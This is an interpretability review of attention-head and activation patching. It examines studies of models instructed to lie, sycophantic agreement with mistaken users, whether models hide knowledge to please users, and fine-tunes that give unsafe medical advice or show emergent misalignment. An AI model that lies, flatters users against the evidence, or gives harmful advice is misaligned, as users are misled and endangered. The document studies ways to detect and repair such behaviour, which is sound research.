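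The best support comes from Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every mistaken user in the test. A probe trained on its activations for right and wrong opinions still separated true from false isolated statements with an AUROC of 0.85, so this model evidently retains the information when it agrees. However, a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Silencing the shared heads also made Qwen3-8B agree less, which would not be expected if those heads carried a signal that the user was wrong and the model failed to use it.

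The second half of the claim requires that something overrides the objection. Pandey used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, the difference between runs in which the model disagreed and runs in which it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B the difference peaked before the final layer, at 127% and 89% above its final value, which Pandey reads as a sign of a separate override. In Llama-3.1-70B the difference grew until the end, so even on that reading the model has no separate override. The reading is doubtful for the smaller models too, because a large difference between the two groups doesn't show that the runs ending in agreement first leaned towards the truth. They may have leaned towards the user all along.

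Evidence from multiple-choice questions suggests that the model does not first reach the right answer and then discard it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never developed a strong preference for the right option once the user had stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues' timing results suggest that this happens because the opinion reaches the last position before retrieval begins, so the retrieval heads fetch the user's answer from the start. The plain run shows that the model had the knowledge to answer correctly, but it seems not to have retrieved that knowledge at the last position.

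Joswin and colleagues make a stronger claim, arguing that authority erases the right answer. They trained probes to identify the correct option of a medical question on runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma-2-9B changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 in the late layers, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing. As in the lying experiments, the probes may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give rather than the correct one. If so, the correct answer could still be present elsewhere in the activations.

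One of their own examples shows that a model can retain the relevant knowledge even when it chooses the wrong answer. Asked to reason step by step about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that the urine would contain little bicarbonate. With the physician's hint, it reasoned the same way but then chose an option with raised bicarbonate. This comes close to registering an error and agreeing anyway, but the evidence is in the model's written reasoning, not in the heads that Pandey identified.

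Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models that "agree anyway" are hiding what they know in order to please the user. They told two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The models also followed a wrong claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. They also found that removing the weights behind sycophancy in open models made those models less responsive to justified corrections.

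## Does a patched head carry the behaviour itself or only the answer?

In most of the experiments on lying and flattery, the donor and recipient runs contained the same question, so a successful patch may have delivered the right answer without changing how the model behaves. Patching between prompts with different answers can show whether the patch transferred the behaviour or only the answer.

### Reusing the heads and reusing the activation

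One way to transfer a patch to new prompts is to keep the same heads but run a fresh donor for each prompt. Campbell and colleagues' 46 lying heads transferred to new subjects this way, as did the heads that Merrill and Srivastava chose using a card game and then patched in other situations. These results show that the heads are part of a pathway that matters for many prompts, but not that they carry the same information each time. They might pass on "the answer is True" for one statement and "the answer is False" for the next.

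The other way is to store one activation and paste it into runs on new prompts. A stored activation cannot contain the answer to a question that the model had not yet read. If it makes a lying model answer a hundred new questions correctly, half of them with "True" and half with "False", the model must be working out each answer in the recipient run, and the activation must be changing what the model does with that answer. This would be stronger evidence that the heads carry a behaviour. A stored activation would also be more useful, because a fresh donor requires an honest run on the same question, which already gives the honest answer.

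Patching a head sometimes carries an answer from one prompt to another, as it did with Chen and colleagues' answer-retrieval heads. A test across prompts therefore needs controls that show whether the patch carried the behaviour itself or only the answer.

### Four tests and their controls

In 2026 a researcher applied four tests to attention heads in three instruction-tuned models, versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were short computations, such as adding or subtracting hours, comparing numbers and ordering dates. The tests ask different questions about a head:

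- **Necessity:** does setting the head's output to zero make the right answer less likely, and does it do so more on this task than on others?
- **Decodability:** can a simple classifier read information about the task from the head's output?
- **Same-prompt repair:** after the head's removal, does restoring its original output at certain positions in the same prompt undo the damage?
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** does the head's output from one prompt make the model perform that prompt's computation in another prompt, which asks for a different one?

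Passing one test does not imply passing the next. Decodability is especially easy to achieve. Random heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well as the chosen heads. Same-prompt repair is also limited evidence, because restoring the head's original output at every position simply cancels the removal. It is useful for finding the positions where the model needs the head. Only cross-prompt transfer tests whether the head's output still has its supposed effect in a new context.

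The researcher used three controls to separate the possible causes of a change in the answer. In the same-answer control, the donor and recipient prompts require different computations but have the same answer. If the scores move about as much as in the main test, the effect is tied to the answer or to the prompt in general. In the same-computation control, the two prompts ask for the same operation in a different context or wording, so a patch that carried only the operation should change little. The random control applies a meaningless intervention of the same size.

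### The time-arithmetic head in Qwen

A case from Qwen shows most clearly why these controls are needed. The task is to work out the time a certain number of hours before or after a given time. Setting the five heads chosen for this task to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. On the other tasks, the drop in log-probability was at most 0.486.

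Head 0 in layer 0 ranked highest of the five. Restoring its original output in the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage caused by its removal, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 0.06. The model therefore depends on this head while processing the question, where one would expect to find an instruction to add or subtract.

The researcher then moved the head's output from an addition prompt (the donor) into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. In the control, where both prompts used the same operation, it rose by 1.338. Since the effect was no larger when the operations differed, the result gives no evidence that the patch transferred the operation. The patch also made impossible times and answers in the wrong format more likely, so it seems to have brought in the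 donor prompt's context in general. The head's position in layer 0 supports this reading, because a head there reads the tokens before any other layer has processed them, and its output is little more than a weighted mixture of the words in the prompt.

Most of the other heads that the model needed while reading the prompt had almost no effect in another prompt, or an effect in the wrong direction:

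| Model and task | Head (layer, head) | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in the donor answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, adding or subtracting hours | 0, 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (same computation: +1.338) |
| Llama, classifying numbers as odd, even, prime or composite | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
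| Mistral, ordering dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

A head in layer 23 of Qwen seems to support the answer. On arithmetic questions, restoring its output at the answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it in the prompt repaired 0.02. Patching the five arithmetic heads at the last four tokens raised the donor's answer by 0.460, and nearly all of that effect came from this head. But the head is not specific to arithmetic, since removing it turned right answers into wrong ones on about 9% of arithmetic prompts and on up to 10% of prompts from other tasks.

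### How far the negative results reach

These failures do not prove that the models lack a portable state. The full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 items per task and fixed templates. The transfer tests used single heads and groups of up to five, so the state might be spread over more heads or sit in the feed-forward networks.

A negative result is also weak evidence unless the method can detect a portable state when one exists. The researcher checked this with positive controls, which succeeded only in some settings. In Qwen, adding a function vector, which represents a task, raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0% after the same vector was added.

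The other positive control used small models trained from scratch to add and subtract the digits from 0 to 9, keeping only the last digit of the result. Three models trained with different random seeds all learned the task perfectly, but only one had a compact, movable representation of the operation. In that model, an intervention raised the rate of overriding the requested operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random intervention of the same size. The other two models cannot show whether the method works, because they had no such representation to find.

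A prompt that tells the model to lie states the task explicitly, so an honest activation has to override that task rather than supply a missing one. Neither positive control shows that the method could detect a state that attention heads carry in a full-sized model when the prompt states a conflicting task.

### How Todd and colleagues built function vectors

The strongest evidence that head outputs can carry an operation comes from function vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted them from prompts that teach a task by example, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings followed by a new word:

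1. Run the model on many such prompts, keep those it completes correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Paste one head's average into the shuffled prompt and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Average this effect over many tasks and keep the strongest heads, which were 10 of 448 in the model GPT-J.
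5. For each task, add up the chosen heads' average outputs after the output projection.

With z̄ for a head's average output and W for its block of the output projection, the function vector for a task is

v = Σ z̄W

where the sum runs over the chosen heads. Todd and colleagues added v to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Because the averages come from prompts with many different answers, v cannot contain the specific answer to a new prompt. It can still contain what those answers have in common, such as being French words.

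When the prompt was a single word with no examples, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the antonym of x without the vector, but produced it 67.7% of the time with the vector.

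The vector might merely make certain words more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capital cities directly into token scores, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test this explanation, they built artificial vectors that gave the same scores to the top 100 words. For capitals, the artificial vector reached 58.1% accuracy and the original 83.2%, so favouring the right kind of word could account for much of the effect. For antonyms, the artificial vector reached 4.8% and the original 48.2%. A vector that matched the scores of all 50,000 tokens reached 39.6% on antonyms, so most of the relevant information appears in the full set of scores, but not in the scores of the top 100 words.

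The vectors can sometimes be combined, which is also hard to explain if they only promote answers. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms and translation, where accuracy was 7% and 6%.

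### Transfer between templates and formats

Todd and colleagues also tested their vectors on 20 other prompt templates, with different labels and punctuation around the examples. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy averaged 40.0%, compared with 6.2% for the unmodified model, but it varied widely between templates.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a much larger test, with 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models. Nadaf extracted a vector under each template and applied it under each of the other seven, giving 4,032 ordered pairs. Each vector is the difference between the average residual stream with 15 examples and without any, rather than a sum of head outputs. The results therefore bear on whether a stored task vector can transfer, but not on which heads write it.

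Accuracy usually fell only slightly when the template changed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% under the original template and 74.4% under the others. On past tenses it fell from 89.2% to 79.3%, and on English-to-Spanish translation, the worst case, from 83.3% to 65.6%. How well a vector transferred depended mainly on how well it worked under its own template.

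However, every template in this study names its task, as in "The opposite of X is". The recipient prompt therefore already specifies the operation, and the vector may only help the model carry it out or answer in a single word, as in the examples. Nadaf found that the vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do without examples, which fits this explanation. The study is a good test of robustness to wording, but a weak test of whether the vector carries the operation by itself.

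Larger changes of format reveal more about what a vector contains. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations from open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

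One of their examples shows the effect on the output. A prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, then gave the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama-3.1-70B favoured the start of the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. They then added antonym vectors from the three formats:

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains in probability |
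|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 percentage points |
| Open questions in French | "su" and "dou", 31 and 27 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, 53 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the vector from French prompts carried both the relation and the language of the answer. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model output an opening bracket, which is how answers began in those prompts.

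These results are compatible with Nadaf's, because Nadaf's templates reword the question but call for the same kind of answer, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the form of the answer. A stored activation apparently carries a task together with the form of its answers, and it transfers well as long as that form stays the same.

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. They selected the heads whose outputs were most alike across prompts with the same relation. The top ten heads on this list and the top ten by patching had one head in common in Llama-3.1-8B and none in the other three models. Vectors built from the format-independent heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format the vectors came from. But they had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt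 but not to start one. The heads that represent a relation most abstractly are therefore mostly different from those that make the model apply it.

### The choice of heads

Function vectors also depend on how researchers choose the heads. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) built them from written instructions such as "Find the antonym" instead of examples. They compared the patching search with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score backwards through the network, and used the latter to find heads whose attention to the words that define the task contributed to the answer. In three models, the 20 heads chosen by relevance propagation gave higher accuracy than the 20 chosen by patching, by up to 19 percentage points.

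The two methods chose mostly different heads. When Pham and colleagues selected heads separately for each task instead of one set for all tasks, both methods worked about equally well. Accuracy rose by up to 16 points when they put each head's average back at that head instead of adding the sum at a single layer. A weak function vector may therefore reflect where the researchers inserted it as well as what the heads carry.

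*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) makes a similar comparison between patching and another method of selecting heads. In one model the two lists of heads overlapped little, and the best result usually came from choosing heads by one method and constructing the vector by the other. On antonyms, one such combination reached 0.82, compared with 0.57 and 0.76 for the two methods on their own. In GPT-J the lists were more alike and performed equally well. The useful heads may vary less between languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of heads that produces effective vectors differs between models but stays much the same across languages.

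Since several sets of heads can supply a working vector, success with one set does not show that the model normally relies on it.

### Separating a rule from an answer

Wessel's experiments on three-token patterns come closest to the test that the lying studies lack. Wessel took the activations of the heads that pass on the pattern's rule in a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with one. In one condition, the two prompts shared tokens. In the other, they followed the same rule but had no tokens in common, so the ten-example prompt could not supply the right answer.

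In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 83% with either donor, compared with about 60% without a patch, so the heads' outputs carried the rule independently of the tokens. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, the donor with different tokens produced only about 69% and 52% of the matched donor's effect, so part of the effect depended on the particular tokens in the prompt.

### A test for the lying heads

In a lying experiment, the donor statement must have the opposite truth value from the recipient's, not just different content. If both statements are true, an honest donor run supplies the answer "True", which is also the right answer for the recipient, so a corrected answer would not show whether the patch carried honesty or only the answer.

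Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let d be +1 for an honest run and −1 for a lying run. The model's answer is then

a = t × d

with +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". Campbell and colleagues left open whether the reversal they found concerns truth, intent or the answer tokens, which correspond to t, d and a.

Suppose we patch head activations from an honest run on "Gold is a gas" into a lying run on "Gold is a metal". Without patching, both runs answer "False". If the heads carry the answer, the patched model will still say "False". If they carry the disposition to be honest, it will judge "Gold is a metal" honestly and say "True".

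This one comparison cannot rule out that the heads carry the truth value of the donor's statement. The lying model would then receive "false", reverse it, and also say "True". Adding lying donors separates all three possibilities. The table shows whether the patched model would answer correctly in each case:

| Donor run | Heads carry the answer (a) | Heads carry the disposition (d) | Heads carry the truth value (t) |
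|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same truth value | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Honest, opposite truth value | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lying, opposite truth value | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Lying, same truth value | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The most telling control is a donor run in which the model was told to lie about a statement with the opposite truth value, so its answer is the right one for the recipient. If patching from this run corrected the recipient as often as patching from an honest donor did, the patch would not have made the model honest in any useful sense.

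The test should use equal numbers of true and false statements that were not used to choose the heads, and report accuracy for each separately. With 200 statements, the standard error near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to tell a clear pattern from guessing. Pairs such as "Gold is a metal" and "Gold is a gas" keep the wording aligned, which matters because the original patch covered 25 positions, including some in the statement itself. Repeating the test with unrelated statements of the same length would then show whether the result depends on shared wording. Patching random heads from the same layers would show the effect of disturbance alone.

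The answer pattern would mean that the original patch carried the answer for a particular statement. It would not prove that the answer was already final, because a patch that carried both the truth value and the disposition could produce the same four results. Either way, the patch would need an honest run on every new question.

The disposition pattern would be evidence for a state that makes the model answer honestly and can be transferred between runs. An activation stored from one honest run could then correct lies about other statements. But that state might only be the absence of an instruction to reverse answers. Researchers could test this by applying the patch to a model that has learned to follow a neutral request to swap "True" and "False". If the patch also stopped the swapping, it would be cancelling reversals in general.

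The truth-value pattern would mean that the reversal happens after the patched heads. But if the original donors used the same statements, they should then have left the lie intact, which conflicts with the existing results. Accuracy near 50% with all four kinds of donor would suggest that patching damages the model. If honest donors worked when they used the same statement but failed with any other, whether true or false, the heads' outputs would probably depend on the statement's content. As with Qwen's function vector, such a failure would not rule out an honest disposition that the instruction to lie had overridden.

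## Does the effect transfer from one model to another?

The 46 heads that Campbell and colleagues patched are positions in one particular model, LLaMA-2-70b-chat, so the list itself is useless for any other model. "Transfer" between models can mean three other things:

- The method transfers if the same search, run afresh on another model, finds heads that suppress the behaviour there.
- The roles transfer if the other model has heads that do the same job, wherever in the network they are.
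- The activations transfer if head outputs copied from one model have the intended effect inside another.

A search for heads to patch can succeed in two models even if they solve the task with quite different heads. Two models can also have heads that play the same role but whose outputs can't be swapped.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

Because a layer adds up the contributions of its heads, swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's output. Training starts from random weights, so the slot a useful head ends up in is a matter of chance. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that head 2 is no closer to head 1 than head 4 is.

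The numbers inside the vectors are arbitrary for a similar reason. In many models, one could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs from different internal numbers. The vectors of two models may also differ in their number of entries.

A head's layer number does give some indication of where to find a similar head in a retrained copy of the model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models from scratch up to 50 times per design, changing only the random seed. For each head in one copy, they looked for the head in another copy whose attention weights on 100 prompts were most similar. The best match was usually in the same layer or a neighbouring one. In a design with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0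 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were also the least reproducible in the other deep designs.

The heads most involved in lying and in following a user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are also in the middle layers, so training that model again might well produce a different set. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model Bali and colleagues trained had 124 million parameters. Two heads with similar attention weights also read from the same positions but may pass on different information.

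A fine-tuned copy is a special case because its training starts from the finished weights of the base model. Many fine-tunes use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes those weights and trains a correction to add to them. Head 3 in layer 14, for example, is then still recognisably the same in both models, and the two residual streams share a coordinate system as long as the correction is small. A researcher can therefore run both models on the same prompt and copy head outputs directly from one to the other.

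### Seventeen heads from a base model

The greedy search described earlier, which stopped at 17 heads, comes from an exploratory 2026 study of such a pair. The donor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the recipient is a LoRA fine-tune of it that gives bad medical advice. On questions unrelated to medicine, the two models' top next token was the same 83% of the time. All 17 heads are in layers 12 to 19 of the model's 28 layers.

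The researcher had another language model judge written answers to 36 held-out medical questions, without telling it which method had produced which answer. The comparison included four other fixes:

| Model or fix | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Patch of 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
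| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The direction in the fifth row is the average difference between the two models' residual streams. A crosscoder is a network trained on the activations of both models to find features that they share or that only one has. Here the crosscoder found no features that were clearly specific to the bad model, and the closest candidate responded to chat-format tokens instead of medical content.

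With the patch, the model calculated a child's dose from body weight instead of recommending a flat 500 mg, and it treated chest tightness after one flight of stairs as a possible heart problem. Safe answers rose from 3 to 27 out of 36, an increase far too large to be chance. But with 36 questions, the 95% interval for the patched model's rate of safe answers (75%) runs from about 59% to 86%. That range includes the base model's 83%, so the study can't show whether the patch fully repaired the model.

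The evidence that the patch is specific to medical advice is weaker. On multiple-choice questions, patching the 17 heads raised the margin of the safe answer over the unsafe one by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But it also raised the margin of the right answer on an unrelated science test by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random components. Accuracy on that test stayed at 100%, so the patch did no visible damage, but a patch that affected only medical advice would not have changed the science margin. The search may have contributed to this increase, because it rejected heads that lowered the science score too far but not heads that raised it. The researcher also compared the 17 heads with random components only on multiple-choice margins, not on written answers.

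Those margins predicted the written answers poorly. The cautious system prompt had a slightly larger margin than the three examples (12.7 logits against 11.7), but the examples produced more than twice as many safe answers.

The base model is given the same question as the fine-tuned model, so the patch could be copying over a particular safe answer instead of general caution, as in the lying experiments. Anyone who can apply the patch also has the base model and could use that instead. The researcher replies that fine-tuning usually adds something worth keeping, and that the patch would remove only the side effect. This study can't test whether the patch is that selective, because the fine-tuned model had learned nothing useful for it to preserve or destroy.

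The researcher repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its bad-advice fine-tune. The first attempt stopped at five components and barely changed the answers. The search rejected nearly every candidate because the limit on how far the science score could fall was too strict. The researcher had derived that limit from each model's own score, which was smaller in Llama. After the researcher tried 13 values for the limit, the search found 14 components, which raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 of 30. The base Llama gave 24. On the same questions, the patched Qwen gave 25 safe answers and its base model gave 22.

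The method worked on a second architecture, but only after retuning. All of these results come from one random seed and one training recipe, and the researcher describes the numbers as worked examples, not measurements.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, supply the missing comparison with random heads, in a smaller model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Training of this kind can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In each fine-tune, they replaced the outputs of five heads with those of the base model:

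| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no patch | Five chosen heads | Five random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads outperformed all ten random sets in each fine-tune, though on only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Three of the five heads were the same in all three fine-tunes, which would almost never happen by chance among 368 candidates. Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of these three heads from one fine-tune into another and recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on which of two fixed responses the model preferred. The same heads can therefore matter in different fine-tunes of one base model, and their activations can to some extent be swapped between those fine-tunes. The result does not extend to models with different base weights.

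### Removing a behaviour and installing it

The 17-head study also tested whether its direction works both ways. The researcher removed the direction from the bad model, or added it to the base model at half the size of the residual stream, and had the judge rate answers to 15 questions:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
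| Base model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction helped, but adding it produced only one more unsafe answer than adding a random direction of the same size. The multiple-choice margin fell from 25.1 to −0.2 logits with the real direction and only to 19.9 with the random one, so measuring the margin alone would have suggested a success.

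The researcher attributes the asymmetry to LoRA leaving the base model's weights in place, so the safe behaviour is still there and easy to restore, whereas nothing compact would install the bad behaviour. However, the researcher did not try patching the bad model's heads into the base model, so the asymmetry has been shown only for a single direction, not for heads.

A broader intervention does install such behaviour. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) took the keys and values that a model stores for the tokens it has already processed, and swapped them between a base model and its LoRA fine-tune. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when it used the stored keys and values of a fine-tune trained on bad medical advice, compared with 0.0% on its own and 7.2% for the fine-tune. Across three models, habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred to the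 base model, but skills such as extracting records into a data format mostly did not. Giving the fine-tune the base model's keys and values removed many of the habits.

This experiment shows that a bad disposition can enter a base model through activations alone, at least when the fine-tuning is light. With full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate, Loos and Eberle found that the fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on the stored keys and values. The patch covers all the heads in every layer, so the experiment doesn't locate the behaviour in a few of them.

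### Where the difference between two models originates

According to the 17-head study, the fine-tuning changed only the matrices through which the feed-forward networks write to the residual stream. If that is right, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and their outputs differ only because the residual stream they receive as input differs. Patching a head could therefore suppress a behaviour even if training did not change that head's weights. But the study's description must be incomplete, because its search began by ranking components by how much their weights had changed, which could not have distinguished between unchanged heads.

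Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separate a component's own change from changes in earlier layers by copying weights instead of activations. They give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, then replace one component's weights in the base model with those from the tuned model. An activation patch would also bring in the effects of changes in earlier layers. If a head has identical weights in both models, a weight patch has no effect, but an activation patch may have a large one.

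The score has the same form as recovery:

E(c) = [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

Here c is the component, and F is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at a chosen layer and a direction that represents the instruction. The team computed this direction by subtracting the tuned model's average activations without the instruction from its average activations with it. They used this measure because instructions such as "write without commas" affect a whole response rather than a single token.

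Sun and colleagues tested six instructions on three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On a task that required writing in capitals, activation patching identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mostly individual feed-forward neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons scored well in both the removal and restoration tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that training probably stored the ability in these neurons, and that the heads collect and pass on the resulting signal.

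To test this account, they traced which neurons feed into the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. Across the six tasks in the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching also found an average of 35% of the traced neurons, and 54% for the best-matching head. The overlap is substantial but leaves many of the traced neurons unexplained.

The method is biased against heads. Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because some models share keys and values between heads. The test would therefore miss any change training made to a head's value matrix. Patching one component at a time also misses changes that work only in combination. Since the score depends on a difference between two models, it can't locate an ability that the base model already had.

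Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model with exact weight patching took about 20 days of computing, compared with 28 seconds for a linear estimate like the one in attribution patching. The two methods' lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared only 49% of their members. Their lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by about two thirds in each of the three models.

### The same method in 36 models

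Success on two or three models does not show how often a method works. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors (sums of average head outputs) on 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation.

For each model and task, the team compared the accuracy with the vector and no examples to the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The default settings followed the original work, with 2 or 16 heads in most models, 2 or 64 in the largest, and the vector at its normal strength. The search tried 2 to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64. In both cases, the team tried every layer and kept the best. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each level:

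| Share of the five-example accuracy | Default settings | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% |

Da Silva and colleagues count a vector as recovering the performance if it reaches the 90% level. By that standard, the default settings worked in a fifth of the pairs and the search worked in about half. The figure for the search is optimistic because they took the highest score among many settings, apparently on the same 50 test words.

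A few heads aren't always enough. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector for capital cities did nothing useful until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. In this model, the information is either spread across many heads or located mostly in heads that the ranking missed. The best layer and strength also varied between models, and the team found no architectural feature that predicted which models would respond.

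The study concerns supplying a task to a model rather than suppressing a behaviour, so its percentages don't apply directly to lying or flattery. But it used a standard method for choosing heads, which had seemed reliable after tests on a handful of models. Most experiments on patching heads to suppress a behaviour have covered one to seven models, and default settings that work in those may need retuning, or fail, in others.

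### Do heads with the same role turn up?

Some heads' roles recur across models. Chen and colleagues found opinion heads in models from three families. Pandey found that the heads for two tasks overlapped in each of twelve models, but this could happen even if no head in one model had a counterpart in another.

*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) more directly compared the roles of retrieval heads, which find a requested fact in a long text, between models. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to extract eight kinds of fact from annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

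For each kind of fact, the team ranked the retrieval heads in each model, ablated the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within a model, the damage spread widely, so heads chosen for one kind of fact also mattered for others. Between models, the team asked two questions:

- If the heads chosen for one task are especially destructive in one model, are the heads chosen for that task also especially destructive in another? Hardly. The correlation explained only 2% to 15% of the variance, depending on the pair of models.
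- If a task collapses easily in one model, does it also collapse easily in another? To some extent. Here the correlation explained 18% to 59%.

When the researchers restored the selected heads' original outputs, the models recovered much or nearly all of the answers' lost log-probability. Restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not have this effect, so the weak match isn't a sign that the researchers had picked irrelevant heads.

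Anand and colleagues conclude that the models use different sets of heads to extract facts, but that the same tasks are vulnerable across models. This could happen without a shared mechanism, because some facts may be harder to find in a report and any damage to retrieval would affect those first. The correlations also rest on little independent data, since there are only eight tasks.

### Activations from a separately trained model

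Copying activations between separately trained models requires a translation. The usual approach is to run both models on the same text and fit a linear map from one residual stream to the other:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried this with two models with the same architecture and tokenizer, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They took the smaller model's state two thirds of the way through its layers, translated it, and inserted it at the same relative depth in the larger model. The translation was excellent by the usual measure, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between translated and real states. They then tested the larger model on 396 questions that require combining several facts, checking whether each reply contained the right answer.

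| What the larger model received | Replies with the right answer |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.84% |
| Text written by the smaller model | 8.33% |
| Its own state, reinserted | 8.84% |
| Translated state, added at low strength | 9.26% |
| Translated state as a replacement | 0.25% |
| The same, scaled to the normal length | 0.76% |
| Translated state from the wrong question | 0.59% |
| Random vector of the normal length | 0.00% |

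Adding the translated state made no reliable difference, and replacing the model's own state with it destroyed the model's performance. This was partly because the translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. Even at the right length, a vector with a cosine of 0.97 to its target has an error about a quarter as long as the vector itself. If the states for different questions differ by less than that, the translation can lose everything that distinguishes them. The results fit this explanation, since a state from the right question did only slightly better than one from the wrong question.

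The lack of improvement from adding the state is less informative than the collapse after replacing it. The larger model had already processed the whole question, so the smaller model's state may have added no useful information. Accuracy was also below 10% from the start. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, this kind of task and one insertion depth.

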